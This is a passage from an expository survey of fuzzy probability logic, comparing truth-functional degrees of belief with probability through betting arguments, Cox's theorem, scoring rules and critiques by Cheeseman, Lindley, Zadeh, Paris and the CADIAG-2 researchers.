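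Most earlier work on probabilistic abduction looked for the most likely explanation of an event, rather than an explanation of its frequency. Flaminio and colleagues also translate this task into fuzzy probability logic. Suppose that a lamp goes out if its bulb fails, or if the mains and the backup battery both fail. The bulb fails with probability ½, the mains with probability ⅓ and the battery with probability ¼. The mains and battery fail together with probability at most ¼, however their failures are related, so the bulb is the preferred explanation.

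### From beliefs to intentions

The work described so far in this section consists of theorems and small worked examples, including the hypothetical robot and bidders. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár still have no complete list of axioms for their 2026 logic, and they want to find other fast fragments of it to make practical implementation possible.

An older line of research came closer to a working system. In 2004 Ana Casali, Lluís Godo and Carles Sierra proposed a graded version of the belief–desire–intention architecture, a common design for software agents. An agent usually either has a belief, desire or intention or lacks it, but in their version all three come in degrees. Each attitude has its own unit with its own logic, and further units handle planning and communication. "Bridge rules" pass conclusions from one unit to another.

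The belief unit follows Hájek, with an operator B whose value may be a probability, for example. Sentences inside B may contain actions, so B[a]φ is the degree to which the agent believes that plan a will bring about φ.

Two operators represent desire, one for how much the agent wants something and one for how much it wants to avoid it. The desire for "φ or ψ" is the smaller of the desires for φ and for ψ, since the agent can count only on getting the less attractive of the two. Unlike its probability, the desire for a disjunction can therefore be lower than the desire for one of its parts.

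A bridge rule computes the degree of an intention from the desire for a goal, the belief that a plan will achieve it, and the cost of the plan. The designer chooses the function. For example, we could take the average of the desire and 1 minus the cost, and multiply it by the degree of belief. Suppose that a traveller wants to rest to degree 0.8 and has two plans:

| Plan | Belief that it brings rest | Cost | Degree of intention |
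|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.54 |
| Nearby beach | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.56 |

The agent would choose the beach by a narrow margin. A different function could reverse the order, and nothing in the logic of belief favors one function over another. The laws of probability constrain the belief column, but the last column depends on the designer's choice of function, much as CADIAG-2's conclusions depended on taking a minimum.

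Casali, Godo and Sierra illustrated the design with a travel assistant and later built a prototype that recommended holiday packages in Argentina. The prototype shows that software can use such graded attitudes, but it did not use the later logics of knowledge and action and did not need to reason about other agents' beliefs.

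## Does the fuzzy treatment capture uncertain belief better than probability?

Statisticians and philosophers have argued that degrees of belief must be probabilities because anyone with other degrees would accept bets that together guarantee a loss, break basic rules of reasoning or be needlessly inaccurate. They made these arguments about crisp sentences, which are either true or false, and didn't discuss fuzzy logic. The arguments may count against truth-functional degrees of belief but not against Hájek's operator P, so we have to test them on each proposal separately.

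### Prices that guarantee a loss

In de Finetti's argument, an agent's degree of belief in a sentence is the price she considers fair for both buying and selling a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true.

Suppose Anna follows the maximum rule for "or". She prices "heads" and "tails" at 0.5 each, so she also prices "heads or tails" at 0.5. If we buy a ticket on "heads or tails" from her at that price, she has to pay out 1 however the coin lands, so she is certain to lose 0.5.

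Few people would knowingly make this mistake, but the rule also causes losses on sentences that aren't certain. Suppose a ball is red, black or yellow, and Anna believes each to degree 1/3. By the maximum rule, she also prices "red or black" at 1/3. We sell her tickets on "red" and "black" for 2/3 in total, and buy a ticket on "red or black" from her for 1/3. If the ball is red or black, she wins 1 on one of her tickets and owes us 1 on ours. If it is yellow, no ticket pays. She loses 1/3 in every case.

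The betting argument is no objection to FP(Ł), because the models of FP(Ł) are exactly the probabilities. The price of a ticket on "heads or tails" is the value of P(heads ∨ tails), which is 1, and not the value of "heads is probable or tails is probable", which is 0.5 under weak disjunction. If the argument is sound, it supports FP(Ł) by giving us a reason to accept FP3 and FP4.

The maximum rule is also right for one kind of bet. From 1975 on, Robin Giles interpreted Łukasiewicz logic in terms of bets (Godo and Gottwald 2015, *Fuzzy Sets and Formal Logics*). In his game, a player who asserts a sentence agrees to pay 1 if it fails a test, and the sentence's truth value is 1 minus the expected loss. A player who asserts "φ or ψ" must choose one of the two and bet on it. If Anna has to choose heads or tails before she looks, she expects to lose 0.5, so the disjunction has the value 0.5. The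 Łukasiewicz connectives therefore make sense for bets, but weak disjunction gives the value of choosing between two tickets rather than the price of one ticket that pays in either case.

The argument is less decisive against operators that use other measures. If Anna knows nothing about a coin, a necessity measure gives 0 to both "heads" and "tails". If these were fair prices, she would sell both tickets for nothing and pay out 1. But she can treat 0 as the most she would pay for a ticket and the possibility of the event, here 1, as the least she would accept for one. No set of bets at these prices guarantees her a loss. Dealers in ordinary markets quote separate buying and selling prices, so it is hard to maintain that a rational agent must always have a single price.

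### Cox's theorem and finite domains

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers and that:

- the degree of ¬φ depends only on the degree of φ;
- the degree of "φ and ψ" depends only on the degree of ψ and the degree of φ given ψ.

With some further conditions, he concluded that we can always rescale such degrees into probabilities.

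Cox's assumption about "and" is weaker than truth-functionality. For a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" both have degree 0.5, so a truth-functional rule has to give "heads and heads" the same degree as "tails and heads". Cox's function can give the first 0.5 and the second 0, because it uses the degrees of "heads" and "tails" given heads, which are 1 and 0.

Cox's function for conjunction, F, must give the same result for both ways of grouping a threefold conjunction, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is well behaved and this equation holds for all numbers x, y and z, F is multiplication on a suitable scale. But a finite domain has only finitely many events, so only finitely many combinations of x, y and z occur. The equation might fail for the other combinations.

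*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first presented in 1996) constructs a measure of belief on a finite domain that satisfies even stronger assumptions than Cox's but cannot be rescaled into a probability. Halpern considers finite domains the most interesting for artificial intelligence, so he advises caution about arguments based on Cox's theorem. This problem with finite domains also affects a well-known proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. According to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), the proof relies on a lemma that requires an infinite set, although Jaynes insisted on working only with finite ones.

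Requiring enough different degrees of belief can repair the theorem. Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* notes that such a condition allows countably many degrees but not finitely many, which excludes an agent with only nine grades of certainty, like those in PNEUMON-IA. Other repairs cover finite domains, and the 2015 paper offers one with an extra assumption that it describes as more natural. So the theorem is correct under suitable assumptions, but they are less obvious than Cox's original ones.

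Supporters of necessity measures can reject an earlier step in the theorem, Cox's assumption that the degree of a negation depends only on the degree of the original sentence. When Anna lost her keys, "they are in the kitchen" and "they are in the car" both had necessity 0, but their negations had necessity 0.6 and 0.9. The theorem is no objection to FP(Ł), whose models are already probabilities.

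### Distance from the truth

A third defence of probability measures how far an agent's degrees are from the truth. It uses a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each degree once we know whether the sentence is true. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, discussed scoring rules as a way to establish that beliefs should be coherent. The usual rule squares the difference between the degree and the truth value. For a coin that we know nothing about, the penalties are the same whether it lands heads or tails:

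| Degrees from | Heads | Tails | Heads or tails | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Necessity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

De Finetti proved that this holds generally. If an agent's degrees are not probabilities, some probability has a lower total penalty in every possible world. Geometrically, the possible worlds are the corners of the convex body, and moving from a point outside the body to the nearest point in it brings us closer to every corner.

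The result depends on the scoring rule. Consider the red, black or yellow ball again, but without squaring the differences. Degrees of 1/3 for each colour have a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whatever the colour is. Degrees of 0 for each colour have a penalty of only 1, although they are not probabilities. Defenders of the squared rule reply that the unsquared one encourages misreporting, because an agent who believes "red" to degree 1/3 minimises her expected penalty by reporting 0. But an expected penalty is an average weighted by probabilities, so this reply assumes that her real degrees of belief are probabilities, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

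The argument also assumes that a degree of belief is an estimate of a truth value. This assumption fits someone who uses the maximum rule to estimate how likely events are. But when Anna gives "heads" a necessity of 0, she means only that she has no evidence for heads, not that she guesses the coin landed tails.

### Is probability all we need?

Some authors concluded that approaches other than probability have no use. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) called the many schemes for reasoning under uncertainty in artificial intelligence unnecessary, since "probability is all that is needed". Lindley claimed that probability can do better anything an alternative method can do, and used examples from fuzzy logic and belief functions to demonstrate this.

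Cheeseman (1985), in *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning*, suggested that fuzzy methods are popular because people treat probabilities as frequencies, which don't apply to a single patient or coin toss. Fuzzy methods then seem necessary for such cases, but he argued that probabilities cover them too if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief. He added that where the two ways of calculating differ, the probabilistic one assumes less.

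Cheeseman is right about truth-functional degrees of belief. Gaines (1978) had shown in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics* that, when the numbers are probabilities, the minimum is the right value for a conjunction only if one event implies the other, apart from exceptions with probability 0. If Anna uses the minimum for "fever and joint pain", she assumes that every patient with the rarer symptom also has the other.

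Gaines also traced the disagreement to the law of excluded middle, which requires "heads or not heads" to have degree 1. Minimum and maximum violate this law, but they satisfy the addition law, because min(x, y) + max(x, y) = x + y. For the fair coin, "heads and tails" and "heads or tails" both get 0.5, and these add up to 1, just as "heads" and "tails" do. Gaines set up a logic that fits both approaches. Adding excluded middle turns it into probability logic, while adding truth-functionality turns it into Łukasiewicz logic. We have good reason to keep excluded middle for coins, but not for vague statements such as "warm or not warm".

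The best-known reply to Cheeseman and Lindley's side also relies on vague sentences. In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI* (1986), Zadeh argued that probability theory can't express enough. His example was "it is very likely that Mary is young", in which both "likely" and "young" are vague. He asked what we can infer from this sentence about the likelihood that Mary is not very young.

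The later logic of vague events can answer a version of his question. Suppose "Mary is young" has probability 0.8 in the sense of an expected truth value, and read "very young" as young ⊙ young. The shortfall of "very young" is at least that of "young" and at most twice as much. "Young" falls short of full truth by 0.2 on average, so "very young" falls short by between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of "Mary is not very young" is therefore between 0.2 and 0.4. We don't need an exact number for "very likely" either, because the formula

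P(¬(young ⊙ young)) → (¬P(young) ⊕ ¬P(young))

is fully true for every state.

A follower of Lindley could get the same result by treating Mary's degree of youth as a numerical quantity and calculating its average. But this requires a scale that gives the degree of youth for each age, which probability theory doesn't supply. So Zadeh's example shows that we need something besides probability to describe what Anna believes about Mary, but it doesn't show that we need another measure of how strongly Anna believes it.

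Some critics tried to derive degrees of membership from probability. Zadeh, in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by V. J. Loginov, who interpreted them as conditional probabilities. On this view, "it is warm" might be 0.6 true at 18 °C because a speaker would call that temperature warm with probability 0.6. Like voting semantics, this interpretation is generally not truth-functional. If no speaker calls the same temperature both warm and not warm, "warm and not warm" gets 0, while the minimum rule gives 0.4.

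*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013), a conference paper from the 1980s, also replied to Cheeseman and defended newer theories for some kinds of uncertain knowledge, especially vague knowledge. In 1995, Zadeh called probability theory and fuzzy logic complementary rather than competitive. By *Probability Theory and Fuzzy Logic* (2002), he had gone further and held that probability theory should itself be based on fuzzy logic.

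### What a degree of truth measures

Hájek didn't claim that fuzzy logic describes belief better than probability does. Hájek and colleagues say that fuzzy logic and probability are different formalisms that address different problems, and they reject calling fuzzy logic a "poor man's probability theory". In *Ten claims about fuzzy logic*, Hájek (1998) urges probability theorists to take an interest in how the two are related.

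If fuzzy logic isn't about belief, its supporters still have to explain what degrees of truth are and why they should be truth-functional. In *A semantics for Fuzzy Logic*, Jeff Paris (1997) considers truth-functional degrees of belief hard to justify, except perhaps because they are easy to compute. He proposes that a vague sentence's degree of truth is the share of an agent's independent arguments that favour it.

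Suppose an agent has three arguments about whether a woman 178 cm tall counts as tall. One is in favour, perhaps because women of her height play basketball, and two are against. "She is tall" is then 1/3 true. An argument for a conjunction is a pair of arguments, one for each half, and its degree of truth depends on which pairs we count:

| Pairs that count | Tall and tall | Tall and not tall | Resulting rule for "and" |
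|---|---|---|---|
| Only pairs that share no argument in the same position | 1/3 | 1/3 | minimum |
| All different pairs | 1/9 | 2/9 | product |
| Only pairs of mutually consistent arguments | 1/3 | 0 | not truth-functional |

Under the last policy, the degrees are probabilities. Under either of the others, the agent accepts "tall and not tall" to some degree because she has an argument for each half. In Paris's account, she replies to critics that she is concerned with how acceptable a sentence is, not with truth or belief. This reply is close to Hájek's distinction, and it means that she can't use her degrees to decide how to bet on a crisp event.

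Paris found no reasonable way to count arguments that leads to the strong conjunction and disjunction of Łukasiewicz logic. This is a problem for applying those connectives to words like "tall" and "warm". It matters less for FP(Ł), where the truth value of an atom is a probability and strong disjunction is used to add probabilities.

### Does P mean "probable"?

Zadeh reports that some critics described fuzzy logic as probability theory in disguise. One could make the same complaint about Hájek's operator, which sets the truth value of Pφ to the probability of φ and seems to add nothing.

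FP(Ł) adds nothing to probability theory as an account of what degrees of belief are, because it allows exactly the same degrees. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár defend the many-valued approach by its simpler syntax and its imprecise comparisons, but these are advantages of a language for describing beliefs, and we could have them without changing our view of belief.

The new description may also help solve old problems. Suppose one forecaster gives "rain" the degree 0.7 and another gives "rain and wind" 0.8. Each assignment is coherent on its own, but the two are incoherent together because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts. Flaminio asks when combining two coherent assignments gives a coherent one, and hopes to answer this with algebraic methods from Łukasiewicz logic. The question was still open in early 2026.

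Even if we accept the operator, "φ is probable" may be the wrong way to read it. Few people would say that heads is probable on a fair coin toss, yet P(heads) is half true. FP3 also makes "heads isn't probable" equivalent to "tails is probable", but in ordinary English the first sounds true and the second false.

Hájek could appeal to the comparative nature of truth values, which he emphasised in *Ten questions and one problem on fuzzy logic*. On this view, what matters is that Pφ is truer than Pψ when φ is more probable than ψ. But many scales preserve this order. If we squared all the values, Pψ → Pφ would be fully true in the same cases as before, but for a fair coin "heads is probable" and "tails is probable" would each have the value 0.25, and FP3 would fail. The need to add probabilities therefore justifies using the probability itself as the truth value, but the order alone doesn't.

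A better reply is that we can define the ordinary word within the logic. The formula Pφ ⊙ Pφ has the value 0 up to a probability of 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. If we want "probable" to be fully true from 0.75 on, we can join two copies of this formula by ⊕:

| Probability of φ | Pφ | Pφ ⊙ Pφ | (Pφ ⊙ Pφ) ⊕ (Pφ ⊙ Pφ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
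| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |

With either definition, "heads is probable" and "tails is probable" are both completely false for a fair coin, as most speakers would expect. So P itself is best understood as a technical term. The objection shows that Pφ does not capture the English word "probable", but it does not affect the logic.

### Two probable events

Suppose rain and a train strike each have probability 0.6. Strong conjunction gives "rain is probable and a strike is probable" the value 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. This seems far too low for a sentence made of two fairly true halves.

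Defenders of the fuzzy treatment can answer that weak conjunction gives 0.6 and is the better translation of "and" here. Strong conjunction serves instead to give the lowest probability that rain and a strike can have together, which is 0.2.

This answer works as long as we remember which question we are asking. For the hundred premises of probability 0.99 considered earlier, the strong conjunction of the atoms has the value 0, which is correct as a guaranteed lower bound on their joint probability but would be absurd as a summary of the evidence. An expert system that uses strong conjunction throughout will often reach no conclusion, while one that uses weak conjunction for joint events will be overconfident.

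### From bounds to a decision

FP(Ł) usually proves only that a probability lies between certain bounds. It doesn't supply a prior, the probability that an agent assigns before seeing the evidence. In the earlier medical test example, if we assume nothing about how common the disease is, the probability of having it after a positive result can be anything from 0 to 1.

The axioms of probability have the same limitation. George Boole posed the problem of finding the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events, and de Finetti called his own result on it the fundamental theorem of probability. The solution is usually an interval. A Bayesian statistician who gets a single number has added a prior, based on data, judgement or a principle such as symmetry. We can add the same prior to a theory in FP(Ł), as we did when we assumed that 1% of the population had the disease.

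Bounds on a probability may not be enough to settle a decision. Suppose Anna rates the trouble of carrying an umbrella at 1 and that of getting soaked at 5. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain is above 0.2. If she can prove from her theory that it is at least 0.3, she can decide. If she can prove only that it is between 0.1 and 0.6, the bounds don't settle the matter, but she must still choose. Lindley's approach always gives her an answer because it requires a single probability, but that answer may depend on a number for which she has little evidence. The objection is therefore sound against using logic alone to guide action, and it applies to the inequality logic as much as to FP(Ł).

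### Truth values in place of meanings

Other criticism came from researchers working on CADIAG-2, the Vienna system that Hájek and Harmancová had criticised. In *T-norm-based fuzzy logics and logics for reasoning under vagueness*, Vetterlein and Adlassnig wanted a logic in which every connective has a natural counterpart in ordinary language and every proof step is an argument people can follow. They concluded that the usual fuzzy logics, including Łukasiewicz logic, don't meet these requirements.

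Vetterlein and Adlassnig mainly object that fuzzy logic treats a sentence's degree of truth as if it were the sentence's meaning. Suppose "the patient has a fever" is 0.3 true and "the patient's knee is swollen" is 0.6 true. Then "if the patient has a fever, the knee is swollen" is fully true, although the two findings may have nothing to do with each other. For any φ and ψ, the formula (φ → ψ) ∨ (ψ → φ) is always fully true, because one of two numbers must be at least as large as the other. They call this formula nonsense when it is put into words. They also object to nested implications such as (φ → ψ) → χ, which don't have a clear reading.

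They tried a logic that allows implication only as the outermost connective. Its rules are those of Belnap's logic, described earlier as a logic of contradictory information. The same inferences are valid whether the sentences are vague or crisp, which they found somewhat disillusioning. When they attached degrees to the implications, the rules for "and" and "or" no longer carried over, because the degrees of the premises don't in general determine the degree of the conclusion. Truth-functional degrees of belief have the same difficulty with crisp sentences.

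This is a serious criticism of using Łukasiewicz connectives for symptoms, but it is much weaker against FP(Ł). The formula (Pφ → Pψ) ∨ (Pψ → Pφ) means that one of two events is at least as probable as the other. This makes sense even if the events are unrelated, because both probabilities are on the same scale. A nested implication between atoms can also have a clear meaning, as when we compared the drop in the chance of rain in Vienna with the drop in Prague. Vetterlein and Adlassnig accept fuzzy logic where we can identify truth values with what the sentences mean. That condition holds for Pφ, whose only content is how probable φ is. They set uncertain data aside as a different problem that calls for a probabilistic logic.

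### Ignorance and single probabilities

Comparing any two events in this way assumes that Anna has a definite probability for each. For the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, symmetry suggests giving "black" the same probability as "red", 1/3. A belief function or a lower probability assigns "black" 0 instead, because there is evidence for "red" but none specifically for "black".

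Daniel Ellsberg used this urn in 1961 to argue that the difference affects choices. Many people prefer a ticket on "red" to one on "black", and also prefer a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". With a single probability, the first preference means that red is more probable than black, and the second means the opposite. Lower probabilities fit both preferences, since red has a higher lower probability (1/3) than black (0), and "black or yellow" has a higher one (2/3) than "red or yellow" (1/3).

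Defenders of a single probability can call these preferences a mistake. They can also represent Anna's ignorance by how easily her probabilities change with new evidence. Suppose she treats all 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow balls as equally probable. She then gives "red" and "black" 1/3 each. If she draws a black ball and puts it back, her probability for black on the next draw rises to about 0.45, while her probability for red stays at 1/3.

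The same evidence barely changes the lower probability. Each probability measure in the set behind it corresponds to one mixture. A black ball rules out only the mixture without any black balls, so the lower probability of black on the next draw rises from 0 to just 1/90. It would stay there even after a hundred black balls in a row. A set of less extreme measures would let the lower probability rise faster, but choosing such a set requires some of the information that Anna was supposed to lack.

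Neither side has a complete answer, and the better choice may depend on the task. Walley (1996) compared Bayesian probability, belief functions, possibility measures and a theory of lower and upper prices as measures of uncertainty for expert systems, emphasizing the last. Shafer (1987), in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes belief functions as using probability "in a looser way", but warns that they too need more structure than a plain collection of if–then rules provides. Before using any of these measures to combine pieces of evidence, someone has to decide how the pieces relate.

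None of this depends on fuzzy logic. For each of the main measures, we can choose between a two-valued and a many-valued logic:

| Measure | Two-valued upper layer | Łukasiewicz upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo's inequalities | Pφ |
| Belief function | their extension to belief functions | P□φ |
| Lower probability | Halpern and Pucella's inequalities | □Pφ |

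The dispute over ignorance is about which measure of uncertainty to use (the table's rows), while Hájek's proposal to treat "probable" as a vague word is about which logic to use for reasoning about that measure (the columns). Lindley's challenge obscured this difference by setting probability against both fuzzy logic and belief functions. If his arguments succeeded completely, they would eliminate the last two rows but not FP(Ł), which is a fuzzy logic of probability.
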